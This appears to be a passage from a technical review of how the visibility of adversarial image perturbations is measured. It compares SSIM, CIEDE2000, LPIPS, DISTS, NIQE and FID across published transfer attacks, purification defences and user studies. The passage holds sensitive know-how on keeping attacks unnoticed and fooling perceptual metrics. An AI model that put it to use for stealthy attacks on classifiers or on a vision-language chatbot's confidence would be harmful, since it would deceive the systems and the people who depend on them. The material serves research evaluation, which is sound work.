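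SSIM's main weakness is that it compares fixed positions. If an image shifts by a pixel or two, fine texture no longer lines up and the covariance drops, although a viewer may notice nothing.

CIEDE2000 measures differences in colour. It builds on the CIELAB colour space, which replaces red, green and blue with lightness (L\*), a green-to-red value (a\*) and a blue-to-yellow value (b\*). The designers of CIELAB wanted equal distances in this space to look about equally large. CIEDE2000 corrects remaining errors by splitting the difference between two colours into lightness ΔL′, colourfulness ΔC′ and hue ΔH′:

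ΔE = √[ (ΔL′/S_L)² + (ΔC′/S_C)² + (ΔH′/S_H)² + R_T · (ΔC′/S_C)(ΔH′/S_H) ].

The S values scale each part according to how sensitive people are to it for the colours being compared, and R_T adjusts for an interaction between colourfulness and hue. The full formula has three more constants, which are usually 1. RMSE has no such weights, so a step in blue counts the same as an equal step in green. An attacker can exploit the difference. Vu and colleagues put part of their perturbation into a\* and b\* only, reasoning that people are less likely to notice a colour change that doesn't affect brightness.

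Zhao and colleagues score a whole image by averaging ΔE over all pixels. This average does not depend on how the changes are arranged, so scrambling the pixels of both images in the same way would not alter it.

Colour scientists often treat a ΔE of about 1 as the smallest difference people can see between two plain patches, and raising a mid-grey pixel from 120 to 136 gives about 6. Zhao and colleagues report an average of 1.02 for CDA at 16/255, although its PSNR implies that nearly every pixel value changes by almost the full 16. Their ΔE figures are probably on a different scale, so readers can use them to rank attacks within the study, but not to judge whether a change is too small to see.

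### LPIPS and DISTS

LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity, uses a neural network that somebody originally trained to classify photographs, usually AlexNet or VGG. Both images go through the network. At each layer, the network produces a grid of positions with a list of numbers at each one. These numbers, called features, respond to edges and simple textures in the early layers and to larger shapes in the later ones. LPIPS scales every list to length 1 and compares the lists position by position:

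LPIPS = Σₗ (1/HₗWₗ) Σ ‖wₗ ⊙ (f̂ₗ(x) − f̂ₗ(x′))‖².

The inner sum runs over the Hₗ × Wₗ positions of layer l, f̂ₗ is the scaled list of features at a position, and the weights wₗ set how much each feature counts. The score is 0 for identical images and rises as they become more different. The weights come from an experiment in which people saw a reference patch and two distorted versions and chose the one closer to the reference. Human judgement affects the score only through these weights, because the features come from a network trained to classify objects.

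DISTS, or deep image structure and texture similarity, also uses the features of a trained classifier, but it compares them with a formula much like SSIM's. For each feature, one term compares the two images' averages over the whole image, and another uses their variances and covariance. The averages don't depend on position, so two photographs of the same lawn can score as similar even if the blades of grass don't line up. Ghildyal and Liu (2023) note in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* that DISTS also blurs the features, which makes the score less sensitive to small shifts.

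### NIQE and FID

NIQE, the Natural Image Quality Evaluator, estimates the quality of one image without an original. It relies on a regularity of photographs. If you subtract the local average from each pixel and divide by the local contrast, the results follow roughly the same bell-shaped distribution in almost any clean photograph. Noise, blur and heavy compression change its shape. NIQE describes the shape in each patch with 36 numbers and then compares their mean ν₁ and covariance Σ₁ with the values ν₂ and Σ₂ from a collection of good photographs:

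NIQE = √[ (ν₁ − ν₂)ᵀ ((Σ₁ + Σ₂)/2)⁻¹ (ν₁ − ν₂) ].

A lower NIQE score is better. The score measures quality and, to some extent, whether an image looks altered when viewed alone, but it can't establish that a change is invisible next to the original. Uniform brightening hardly affects the score, because subtracting the local average removes the added brightness. A grainy photograph may have a poor score before an attack, so a comparison of attacks should use the change in score.

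The Fréchet Inception Distance, FID, compares two sets of images. Researchers designed it for image generators, where no original exists for each generated picture. An Inception-v3 classifier turns every image into a list of 2,048 features, and each set is then summarised by the mean μ and covariance Σ of its features:

FID = ‖μ − μ′‖² + Tr(Σ + Σ′ − 2(ΣΣ′)^½),

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. A low FID means that the two sets look alike to Inception. Shuffling the order of the pictures makes no difference, so the FID doesn't record whether any particular image still resembles its own original.

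The first term of the formula matters a great deal for attacks, because an attack that moves the features of all photographs in the same direction shifts their mean, and the FID grows with the square of that shift. Movements in different directions partly cancel out in the mean.

### What LPIPS and SSIM values mean

LPIPS and SSIM have no natural unit, so a value like 0.24 is hard to interpret without a comparison. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) provide two harmless reference points in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*. They re-encoded photographs as high-quality JPEGs and, separately, cropped photographs by two pixels and resized them. Their attack, capped at 8/255, changes how confident a chatbot appears without changing its answer. The other attack figures here come from Eddoubi and colleagues and cover all the altered images in the main part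 of RAID.

| Change to the image | LPIPS (lower is closer) | SSIM (higher is closer) |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG re-encoding, quality 95 | 0.006 | 0.967 |
| Confidence attack, 8/255 | 0.067 | 0.892 |
| Two-pixel crop and resize | 0.074 | 0.696 |
| RAID attack, 8/255 | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| RAID attack, 16/255 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| RAID attack, 32/255 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

At 8/255, both attacks have an LPIPS close to the small crop's and more than ten times the JPEG file's. At 16/255, the RAID attack has about three times the LPIPS of the crop. A cap of 16/255 therefore allows much larger changes than routine image handling causes, at least by this measure.

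By LPIPS, the crop is a minor change, about the same as an attack at 8/255, but by SSIM it is far worse than either attack at 8/255 and not much better than the RAID attack at 16/255. This is probably because cropping and resizing moves fine detail out of place. Using the crop as the standard for "harmless" would therefore set a strict limit with LPIPS and a very lenient one with SSIM.

The scores also vary widely between images, which the averages don't show. For RAID at 8/255, the standard deviation of LPIPS is 0.07, almost as large as the mean. In the confidence attack, the mean was 0.067, but one image reached 0.385. Khanmohammadi and colleagues report that a minority of their changes are visible on close inspection, and they claim only that the perturbation is small.

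Scores from different studies aren't strictly comparable either. PGD at 16/255 had an LPIPS of 0.175 in Zhao and colleagues' tests, compared with 0.24 for RAID, which also uses PGD. The difference may come from the pictures, which weren't the same in the two studies, or from the step size. Eddoubi and colleagues moved each pixel value by 0.03, or almost 8/255, at a time, so a value can reach the cap of 16/255 in three moves. If more values reach the cap, the overall change would be larger. They used smaller moves of 0.01 at 8/255, so the jump in LPIPS between 8/255 and 16/255 may not come from the cap alone.

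Eddoubi and colleagues sensibly caution that a lower LPIPS indicates less measured distortion but doesn't prove that people can't see the change. None of the values in the table marks the point at which a change becomes visible.

### When an attack disturbs the metric

LPIPS, DISTS and FID measure distortion using the features of a trained classifier, and attacks are designed to disturb such features. A high score may therefore partly reflect the attack's success, and comparing success with visibility would then count success twice. SSIM and RMSE don't use these features, so they don't have this problem.

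*Latent Magic* (2023) argues that a perturbation computed on Inception changes the features FID uses, so the score no longer reflects how different the images look. The paper extends the objection to LPIPS, arguing that such metrics compare distributions of images and that adversarial images lie outside the normal distribution. FID does compare distributions, but LPIPS compares one image with its original. The objection about trained features still applies to both metrics.

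Ghildyal and Liu tested how easily an attacker can mislead metrics. Each test set had three image patches, a reference and two distorted versions. They kept the 12,227 sets for which every human judge had picked the same version as closer to the reference, then perturbed that version to make the metric rate it as the worse one. With PGD, no colour value changed by more than about 4 steps out of 255. In a separate test, they changed only one pixel. The table gives the share of judgements that flipped among those where the metric initially agreed with people.

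| Metric | PGD, up to about 4/255 | One pixel |
|---|---|---|
| L2 norm | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 54% | 18% |
| LPIPS with AlexNet | 78% | 82% |
| LPIPS with VGG | 88% | 66% |
| DISTS | 21% | 67% |

The L2 norm is a useful baseline because it has no trained features to attack. Its ranking of two versions flips only where they were already close in distance. DISTS held up about as well as L2 against PGD, so trained features don't necessarily make a metric fragile. LPIPS was much easier to attack. SSIM was also vulnerable, even though it is a formula with no trained features.

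The one-pixel results are harder to interpret. Ghildyal and Liu consider a single changed pixel suitably imperceptible, but Zhang and colleagues called such changes arguably among the most visible. A metric's strong reaction to a stray white dot may therefore be correct. Ghildyal and Liu checked the images by eye and assumed that people's preferences would stay the same, without collecting new votes.

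They also found that attacks on metrics transfer. They aimed a perturbation at the AlexNet version of LPIPS, first shifting pixels slightly and then adding ten steps of PGD. On 2,726 sets of images, it flipped 28% of the correct judgements by LPIPS with VGG, 21% of those by DISTS, 16% of those by SSIM and 9% of those by L2. So a metric can be fooled even when the attacker used a different network. If an attack keeps LPIPS low as part of its search, a low LPIPS afterwards is therefore weak evidence of stealthiness, and another learned metric may not be a fully independent check.

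These attacks targeted the metrics, however, whereas a transfer attack targets a classifier, and any effect on the metric is accidental. The results of Zhao and colleagues allow a rough test of the size of this effect. PGD and three other attacks in their study had a PSNR of at least 27.9 dB at 16/255, so all four changed the images by nearly the same amount. DSM trains a special surrogate, while TI, like DI, is an input augmentation attack.

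| Attack | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | Success against Inception-v3 | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 28.1 dB | 0.714 | 0.175 | 43.6% | 33.8 |
| DSM | 27.9 dB | 0.712 | 0.177 | 57.3% | 45.9 |
| TI | 27.9 dB | 0.712 | 0.178 | 63.0% | 54.7 |
| DI | 28.0 dB | 0.713 | 0.176 | 69.8% | 66.1 |

PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS barely differ across the four attacks, but FID almost doubles from PGD to DI, rising with the success rate against Inception-v3. The simplest explanation is that FID measures how badly the attacks confuse Inception. Four attacks are too few to confirm this, and FID might reflect some visible difference that the other metrics don't capture, but that difference would have to follow the success rate by coincidence.

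LPIPS looks much better here. It barely changes, even though success against VGG19, another target, rises from 72.7% for PGD to 99.1% for DI. Zhao and colleagues computed LPIPS with AlexNet, an older and simpler network than their ResNet-50 surrogate. LPIPS might be affected more if it used features closer to the surrogate's.

### CDA's FID of 1,099

In the study by Zhao and colleagues, the FID of CDA rose unusually sharply, from 75.6 at 8/255 to 1,098.6 at 16/255, a more than 14-fold increase. For PGD and the other attacks, doubling the cap multiplied the FID by between 1.3 and 4.1.

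Part of the increase reflects a real change in the images. Between the two caps, CDA's PSNR falls from 30.5 to 24.2 dB, so its RMSE roughly doubles. Its SSIM falls from 0.80 to 0.61 and its LPIPS rises from 0.10 to 0.34, so the perturbation becomes easier to see. But the momentum attack MI has similar values at 16/255 (PSNR 24.9 dB, SSIM 0.58, LPIPS 0.29), and its FID is only 47.6. CDA's images are unlikely to look 23 times worse.

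CDA's success against Inception-v3 changed much more abruptly, from 34.4% of the images at 8/255 to 97.8% at 16/255. That fits the idea that the FID reflects whether an attack fools Inception-v3, but it can't be the whole explanation, because GAPF, another generator attack, fooled Inception-v3 on 99.2% of the images at 16/255 and had an FID of 215.

The direction in which the features move may be the missing part of the explanation. Zhao and colleagues attribute the high FIDs of generator attacks to perturbations that hardly depend on the image. CDA is an extreme case, since almost all its images end up classified as harps. If the perturbation pushes every photograph towards the same region of Inception's features, the shifts add up in the first term of the FID instead of cancelling out. If this term accounts for nearly all of the score, the mean moved by √75.6, or 8.7, at 8/255 and by √1,098.6,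 or 33.1, at 16/255. Doubling the change in the pixels would then have moved the features almost four times as far. A network can respond that way when a pattern becomes strong enough to override the content of the picture. Zhao and colleagues don't report the two terms separately, so their results don't test this explanation directly.

Tiny changes can produce an enormous FID. In *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs*, Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022) used 100 steps of PGD to push each ImageNet photograph's Inception features as far as possible from the original features. With changes capped at 0.005, or about 1.3 on the 0–255 pixel scale, the FID between the altered and original photographs was 3,013. With a cap of 0.01, or about 2.6, it was 7,929. The altered photographs look the same as the originals, but their FID is several times CDA's.

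They also did the reverse, adjusting images of random noise until each one's Inception features matched those of a real photograph. The results still looked like noise, but their FID to ImageNet was only 1.05. So neither a high FID nor a low one proves whether an attack is visible.

These are worst cases, because the perturbations target Inception, the network that FID uses. Ordinary PGD on a ResNet-50 has an FID of only 33.8, even though its cap of 16/255 is far larger. FID therefore depends much less on the size of a perturbation than on whether Inception is sensitive to its direction. Inception is apparently sensitive to the direction of CDA's perturbations.

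Alfarra and colleagues propose replacing Inception with a version trained to resist attack. When they attacked their most robust version with the same cap of 0.01, the FID was 4.5 instead of 7,929. Recomputing CDA's score of 1,099 with such a network would show how much of it remains.

Even the robust version is still too sensitive to adversarial changes. An attack with a cap of 0.02, about 5 steps out of 255, gave an FID of 92. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, about 51 steps, gave only 61, although anyone would notice noise that strong.

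## Measured differences between attacks at the same budget

In *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks* (2022), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues measured the success and visibility of 23 transfer attacks and plain PGD, all at a budget of 16/255. They used 5,000 ImageNet photographs, about five per class, that four convolutional networks all classified correctly. The surrogate was ResNet-50, and the targets were DenseNet-121, VGG19, Inception-v3 and ViT, a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and relates them to each other.

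Each attack used only its core technique. Papers often test a new attack combined with an older one, which makes it hard to tell what the new part contributes. The momentum attacks ran for 10 steps because they stop improving by then and can get worse with more. The other iterative attacks ran for 50 steps. Input augmentation attacks averaged the gradient over five transformed copies of the image at every step.

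Zhao and colleagues expanded the preprint into *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*. The 2025 version adds two more realistic targets: PubDef, a network trained specifically to resist transfer attacks, and Google's commercial Cloud Vision service. It also adds results at 8/255, a user study and repeated runs, in which the standard deviation of success rates was at most 1.3 points. The visibility scores stayed the same, but a few success rates changed without explanation. The rate for SGM, which refines the surrogate, dropped from 90.3% to 79.1% on DenseNet-121, though another comparison in the revision still lists 90.3%. The figures below come from the revision.

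| Attack | Family | PSNR | LPIPS | Success, DenseNet-121 | Success, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Baseline | 28.1 dB | 0.175 | 79.6% | 21.2% |
| DI | Input augmentation | 28.0 dB | 0.176 | 99.0% | 36.9% |
| FIA | Feature disruption | 26.5 dB | 0.225 | 97.5% | 61.8% |
| TAP | Feature disruption | 25.7 dB | 0.314 | 77.0% | 28.0% |
| MI | Gradient stabilization | 24.9 dB | 0.290 | 85.7% | 31.4% |
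| CDA | Learned generator | 24.2 dB | 0.337 | 99.2% | 82.1% |

ViT misclassifies 5.3% of the photographs without any attack, so its rates are slightly inflated.

The attacks' RMSE ranges from 10.0 for PGD to 15.7 for CDA, close to the maximum of 16. CDA's RMSE is probably this high because a generator's raw output has no limit until a final step clips it to the budget. Every colour value that the generator changed by more than 16 ends up at that limit.

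Attacks with nearly the same RMSE can still differ a lot in LPIPS. NI, which uses Nesterov's variant of momentum, has an RMSE of 12.7 and an LPIPS of 0.300. ILA, which disrupts features, has an RMSE of 12.5 and an LPIPS of 0.223. So matching these two attacks on RMSE would not have given them similar LPIPS values.

### Do stronger attacks distort more?

Zhao and colleagues conclude that stealthiness may be at odds with transferability, because almost all transfer attacks score worse than PGD on visibility and the more successful ones tend to be more visible.

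DI, TI and DSM distort images only slightly more than PGD. DI's RMSE is about 1.5% larger than PGD's and its LPIPS is 0.001 higher, while its success rate on DenseNet-121 is 19 percentage points higher. TI and DSM are almost as close to PGD in distortion, and their success rates are 96.9% and 95.7%. These differences in distortion are too small to support the claim that the three attacks succeed more often because their changes are more visible.

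The second can be tested with a rank correlation. Put the attacks in order of success and then in order of distortion. The correlation is 1 if the two orders are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The published results have 25 entries, counting PGD and two versions of RFA, and they give these correlations:

| Target | Success and RMSE | Success and LPIPS | Success and FID |
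|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.55 |
| VGG19 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.75 |
| ViT | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.73 |

On DenseNet-121 and VGG19, attack success has almost no correlation with RMSE or LPIPS. On the two harder targets, the correlation is moderate for RMSE and weak for LPIPS. Only FID supports the claim on all four targets, and it may partly reflect how well an attack fools Inception-v3, the network used to compute it. FID's correlation of 0.75 with success against Inception-v3 is consistent with this but doesn't prove it, since the correlation for ViT is almost as high.

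The relation is weak on DenseNet-121 partly because the target is too easy. Five entries reach 99% or more, which leaves little room to distinguish the best attacks. DI and CDA are practically tied there, but on ViT, CDA succeeds more than twice as often as DI. CDA's extra distortion would therefore seem wasted if judged on DenseNet-121 alone, but might well seem worthwhile if judged on ViT.

The generators account for much of the trend on ViT. Without these five attacks, the correlation drops from 0.51 to 0.32 for RMSE and from 0.28 to 0.09 for LPIPS. Their success doesn't come from distortion alone, because they also had the advantages of additional training data and, for four of the five, a deeper network to train against (ResNet-152 rather than the ResNet-50 that the other attacks used).

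An attack can also distort an image more without succeeding more often. TAP and AA, which disrupt features, are clearly more visible than PGD, with LPIPS values of 0.314 and 0.246, but they succeed less often on DenseNet-121, at 77.0% and 61.8%. AA pulls the image's features towards those of a picture from another class and ignores the ordinary classification loss, which Zhao and colleagues give as the reason for its poor results. On ViT, however, TAP and AA beat PGD by 7 and 5 points.

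Dai and colleagues report a second set of results at 16/255, with different photographs and several newer attacks. GRA, MDCSMEF and OPS collect gradients at several points around the current image instead of one. MDCSMI uses momentum with step sizes that shrink separately for each colour value, and DIM combines DI with momentum. The success rates are averages over eight models, including the surrogate.

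| Attack | Success | PSNR | LPIPS | NIQE | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 32.0% | 28.6 dB | 0.155 | 8.3 | 40.9 |
| MI | 42.9% | 26.9 dB | 0.289 | 13.1 | 59.9 |
| MDCSMI | 46.7% | 25.6 dB | 0.343 | 23.7 | 73.3 |
| DIM | 57.1% | 26.9 dB | 0.296 | 10.3 | 76.4 |
| GRA | 74.7% | 26.6 dB | 0.262 | 7.9 | 97.5 |
| MDCSMEF | 81.2% | 28.1 dB | 0.214 | 7.1 | 112.3 |
| OPS | 96.1% | 26.2 dB | 0.293 | 6.8 | 143.2 |

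FID rises with each increase in attack success. LPIPS rises sharply from PGD to MI but shows no clear trend after that, and its rank correlation with success across all seven attacks is only 0.14. NIQE, which is computed without the original image, tends to improve as success rises, with a correlation of −0.75 (lower NIQE is better). OPS has the best NIQE, even though it succeeds three times as often as PGD.

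A possible reason is that NIQE is sensitive to fine speckle, and averaging gradients over nearby points may produce smoother patterns. Dai and colleagues don't test this. Whether the stronger attacks look worse at 16/255 depends on the metric. MDCSMEF is the clearest exception to the supposed trade-off. It almost doubles MI's success rate and beats MI on PSNR, LPIPS and NIQE.

### RFA and the choice of metric

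RFA is hard to place in a single ranking. Its SSIM of 0.751 is the best in the study, but its PSNR is much lower than PGD's, and its RMSE of 15.1 is about 50% higher. Its LPIPS of 0.226 is about the same as FIA's. RFA's surrogate is a network trained to resist changes of up to 8/255.

To see where the high SSIM comes from, Zhao and colleagues split it into brightness, contrast and structure. RFA scores 0.916 on structure, 8.2% above the next best attack, and 0.893 on contrast, 13.6% above the next best. These two scores multiply to about 0.82, so the rest of the SSIM loss would have to come mainly from brightness, which fits their suggestion that RFA's changes are mostly smooth. The calculation is approximate because the scores are averages over many windows.

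CDA and RFA show the limits of a pixel budget. Both attacks have a cap of 16/255 and an RMSE above 15, so they would count as nearly equal even in a comparison that matched both norms. But CDA's SSIM (0.605) and LPIPS (0.337) are both much worse than RFA's.

RFA's success rate is just as uneven. It fools DenseNet-121 on 77.7% of the images and VGG19 on 68.7%, less than PGD in both cases. On ViT it reaches 73.3%, second only to CDA. Against a network trained to resist attack, RFA reaches 62.0% and PGD 22.1%, no more than that network's error rate on unaltered photographs. The robust surrogate apparently relies on features that ViT and the resistant network also use, but that ordinary convolutional networks use less.

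The study includes a second version, RFA2, which uses a surrogate specially trained to resist only very small L2 perturbations. RFA2 gets less attention but may be more interesting, because it fools ViT about three times as often as PGD without a conspicuous perturbation. It fools DenseNet-121 on 99.1% of the images and ViT on 63.1%. Its SSIM is 0.720, its LPIPS is 0.185, and its PSNR is 27.1 dB. Compared with PGD, that is slightly more distortion by PSNR and LPIPS and slightly less by SSIM.

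### Separating momentum from input transformation

In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, DI is about as visible as PGD. In those by Dai and colleagues, DIM is about as visible as MI. The two results look contradictory only if one takes DI and DIM for the same attack, which is easy to do because papers often run DI with momentum built in. Both groups computed LPIPS with AlexNet and used ResNet-50 as the surrogate, so their LPIPS values can go into one table:

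| | Without DI | With DI |
|---|---|---|
| Without momentum | 0.175 (Zhao and colleagues), 0.155 (Dai and colleagues) | 0.176 (Zhao and colleagues) |
| With momentum | 0.290 (Zhao and colleagues), 0.289 (Dai and colleagues) | 0.296 (Dai and colleagues) |

Adding DI raises LPIPS by 0.001 without momentum and by 0.007 with it. Adding momentum raises LPIPS by 0.115 to 0.134, so nearly all of DIM's extra visibility comes from momentum.

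In the tests by Dai and colleagues, momentum raised average success by 11 points, and adding DI to momentum raised it by another 14. Adding DI caused almost no increase in LPIPS, whereas momentum increased it substantially. DIM and MI had almost the same PSNR in their tests because both use momentum, and DI mainly changes which colour values go up or down.

Zhao and colleagues used 5,000 photographs from ImageNet's validation set, while Dai and colleagues used 1,000 from the 2017 competition. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, DI caused little visible distortion but took more computing time than MI, because it ran for 50 steps with five copies per step, or 250 gradient calculations per image, compared with ten for MI. Dai and colleagues ran both MI and DIM for ten steps, so their comparison of these two attacks is cleaner.

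The number of copies also affects which attack performs better. With an Inception-v3 surrogate and ResNet-50 as the target, VT, which adds random noise to its copies, reached 68.6% with 20 copies, and DI reached 65.4% with one. With 20 copies, DI reached 76.5%. Attacks with the same pixel budget can use different amounts of computation, and part of the progress reported at 16/255 may come from extra gradient calculations.

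Zhao and colleagues attribute DI's lead over the other augmentation attacks to input diversity, which they measure by how much each transformation changes the surrogate's top score (0.23 for DI and 0.0017 for TI). Diversity can't fully explain the attacks' performance, because TI has less than a hundredth of DI's diversity but comes within about two points of DI on DenseNet-121.

Attacks that combine momentum and DI transfer better than attacks that use only one. Zheng and colleagues computed perturbations on five surrogates at 4/255 and tested them on 31 other models. The plain iterative attack succeeded 22.2% of the time on average, momentum alone 30.1% and DI alone 30.0%. Together they reached 43.5%, a gain of 21 points, compared with about 8 for each alone. The paper doesn't report how visible the combined perturbations are. Since momentum tends to fill more of the budget, some of the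 gain may come from larger changes under the same cap.

Many published attacks include momentum by default, so a high LPIPS may come from momentum rather than from the attack's new component. The fairest check is to run the new component without momentum as well, as Zhao and colleagues did for DI. They also found that adding DI or MI left the order of attacks within a family largely unchanged, but they warn that combined attacks need more computation and produce less stealthy images.

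### How the PGD baseline changes with its schedule

PGD's distortion depends on the number and size of its steps, so comparisons with PGD depend on them too. With a cap of 16, its RMSE was about 7 in the typical figures from Chen and colleagues, 9.5 for Dai and colleagues and 10.0 for Zhao and colleagues. Dai and colleagues ran PGD for ten steps of 2/255, slightly larger than the 1.6/255 steps in their other attacks. Zhao and colleagues don't state their PGD step schedule.

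Adding clipping to the coin-toss model of an attack makes the effect easier to see. If every step is 2 up or 2 down at random, the RMSE after ten steps is 2√10, or 6.3. More steps let the value wander further from where it started, until the cap stops it. At the edge, an outward step has no effect and an inward step moves the value back by 2. In the long run, all 17 possible changes (−16, −14 and so on up to 16) become equally likely, and the RMSE settles at

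2 · √(8 · 9 / 3) = 9.8.

The RMSE levels off at a higher value when the steps are larger. With steps of 8, the only possible changes are −16, −8, 0, 8 and 16, which gives an RMSE of 11.3.

| Random steps under a cap of 16 | RMSE | PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps of 1.6 | 5.1 | 34.0 dB |
| 10 steps of 2 | 6.3 | 32.1 dB |
| 50 steps of 2 | 9.6 | 28.5 dB |
| Very many steps of 2 | 9.8 | 28.3 dB |
| Very many steps of 8 | 11.3 | 27.1 dB |

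Increasing the number of steps from 10 to 50 causes a loss of 3.6 dB here, even though the steps are random. This loss is larger than the 3.3 dB gap between PGD and MI in the study by Zhao and colleagues.

Real gradients aren't coin tosses, but the long-run value for coin tosses is close to what Zhao and colleagues measured. They ran DI, TI and DSM for 50 steps and got RMSEs between 10.2 and 10.3. PGD's RMSE of 10.0 suggests that it also ran for many steps. If so, the cap may partly explain DI's near tie with PGD, because long runs without momentum tend towards a similar RMSE whatever the gradient. The same DI images might look noticeably worse when compared with those from a ten-step PGD.

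The PGD attack of Dai and colleagues reached an RMSE of 9.5 in only ten steps, which random steps of the same size would not do. In the simple model, about 70% of each value's steps would have to go in the same direction to reach that RMSE. Two PGD baselines can therefore have similar RMSEs because one takes many steps and the other's steps go in the same direction more often.

How much distortion momentum appears to add depends on the baseline. Zhao and colleagues report an RMSE of 14.6 for MI, which is 46% more than their PGD but about double the typical figure from Chen and colleagues. Measurements of MI also vary. Dai and colleagues found an RMSE of 11.5, although the LPIPS was nearly identical (0.289 and 0.290). Different step sizes could explain the gap in RMSE, but it is less clear why LPIPS barely differed. Different photographs may account for some of this.

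Zhao and colleagues recommend plotting success against the number of steps to avoid stopping an attack too early or running it too long. Plotting distortion against the number of steps as well would show how much of an attack's visibility depends on how many steps it runs.

### What a machine can recognise

Perturbations made under the same cap differ enough that a trained network can often identify the attack that produced them, a task Zhao and colleagues call attack traceback. They altered 500 photographs with each attack, then trained a ResNet-18 on 400 images per attack and tested it on the other 100. It identified the correct attack 60.4% of the time and the correct family of attacks 75.6% of the time.

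The network's accuracy varied widely between attacks. The preprint by Zhao and colleagues has a full breakdown, in which the average is slightly lower, at 58%. Apart from the generators, the attacks that the network recognised best were MI (98 of 100 images), ILA (97), AA (91) and TAP (87). It identified PGD in only 18 images, DI in 15, Admix in 5 and TI in 2. It often mistook DI for DSM or SGM, whose PSNR and LPIPS are almost the same as DI's.

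The attacks with the least measured distortion were mostly the hardest to identify, although distortion isn't the only factor. The network never identified PI (LPIPS 0.303), because it attributed nearly all PI images to NI or MI, which are closely related attacks. Without those two among the options, PI might have been easy to identify. A low traceback score can therefore mean that an attack resembles other attacks, rather than that its images look like ordinary photographs.

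Zhao and colleagues trained and tested the network only on photographs altered at 16/255, with no unaltered ones. It is still unknown how quickly the traces fade as the budget falls to 8/255 or 4/255, and whether they fade sooner for DI than for CDA. A proper test would mix unaltered photographs with ones altered at several budgets and report how often the network detects each attack at a fixed false-alarm rate.

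Zhao and colleagues also tried traceback without the image. They trained a simpler classifier, a support vector machine, on only the labels the attacked model gave. It identified the attack correctly 14.6% of the time from the top label alone and 18.5% of the time from the top five. Accuracy fell to 17.0% with all 1,000 labels in order, probably because most of the extra labels are noise. These rates are far below those of the image classifier but about four times the rate from guessing.

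The attacks can also be compared on images that a program has cleaned before classification. NRP is a network trained to remove perturbations that disrupt features. DiffPure adds random noise to the image, then removes the noise and, ideally, the perturbation with it. The table gives each attack's success rate after cleaning.

| Attack | After NRP | After DiffPure |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 78.9% | 13.1% |
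| DI | 81.4% | 16.1% |
| MI | 49.4% | 21.4% |
| RFA | 21.0% | 69.4% |
| CDA | 3.9% | 62.0% |

NRP almost eliminates CDA but does little against DI, and DiffPure does roughly the opposite. Zhao and colleagues say the defences handle different patterns because NRP was trained on smooth perturbations, while DiffPure works with fine random noise. CDA's 3.9% is oddly low, since the model behind NRP misclassifies 9.8% of unattacked photographs, but the contrast between the two defences is too large to be an accident. Even at the same pixel budget, an attacker's choice of attack would depend on which defence they expect.

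## What people notice in user studies

Image metrics often differ on which attack is more visible, so several research groups have shown attacked images to people. Their results vary widely, partly because the groups gave people different tasks.

In one task, participants look at the original and the altered picture and say whether they are the same. This measures imperceptibility in the strict sense, but the answer depends on the viewing conditions. Someone who can look back and forth between the two pictures will probably notice more than someone who sees each for one second.

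Other studies ask viewers to choose which of two pictures looks better or more realistic. If one is the original and viewers can't tell them apart, they should choose the altered one half the time. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) used this design for two attacks, one that changes colour and one that changes texture, instead of adding noise. Each pair appeared for three seconds, and 598 online workers took part. They chose the altered picture 47.6% of the time for the colour attack and 43.3% for the texture attack.

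The paper fairly concludes that workers had a hard time telling the pictures apart. But they chose the picture altered by the texture attack only 43.3% of the time, and with at least ten workers judging each of 600 pairs per attack, that is too far below 50% to be chance. If everyone who noticed the change chose the original and everyone else guessed, about 13% noticed the texture attack and 5% noticed the colour attack.

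When participants choose between two altered pictures, their choice only ranks the two attacks. Both perturbations might be invisible in normal use, or both might be obvious.

In a third task, participants pick out altered pictures without seeing the originals. This task most resembles a content moderator's work, but its results are easy to misread.

### Detection rates and false alarms

A detection rate is the share of altered images that viewers flag. Viewers can raise it by flagging more images, so it means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of clean images that they flag.

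Suppose Anna and Ben each look at 100 altered photographs and 100 clean ones. Anna flags 60 of the altered photographs and 50 of the clean ones. Ben flags 40 altered and 2 clean. Anna has the higher detection rate, but she does little better than chance at telling altered photographs from clean ones. Although Ben misses more of the altered photographs, 40 of the 42 he flags are altered.

Psychologists often combine the two rates into a single measure of sensitivity:

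d′ = z(H) − z(F).

H is the detection rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Guessing gives a d′ of 0, however many images the viewer flags. Anna's d′ is 0.25 and Ben's is 1.80.

### When viewers have the original

People can notice a perturbation even when it stays within a norm limit. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) found that people saw some images perturbed within commonly used limits as different from the originals.

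Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, measured how visibility grows with the size of the limit. They recruited viewers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Viewers saw one picture for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second and the other picture for a second, then answered "same" or "different". They collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs.

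Some pairs were sentinels, with two identical pictures. Viewers called 4.1% of these different, which is the false-alarm rate. The table shows how often they called altered pictures different, at three limits for each attack.

| Attack | Small limit | Medium limit | Large limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity (2, 4 and 8 out of 255) | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| L2 | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| JPEG (changes the compressed image data) | 6% | 16% | 51% |
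| StAdv (shifts pixels) | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| ReColorAdv (changes colours) | 14% | 42% | 75% |
| PPGD (limited by LPIPS) | 7% | 9% | 25% |
| LPA (limited by LPIPS) | 14% | 27% | 45% |

For the L-infinity attack, the detection rate is only 7 points above the false-alarm rate at a budget of 4/255, but 35 points above it at 8/255. TA-Bench chose 8/255 to keep perturbations almost imperceptible, but these results suggest that it is too high for that, at least when the viewer has the original for comparison. The study didn't test 16/255.

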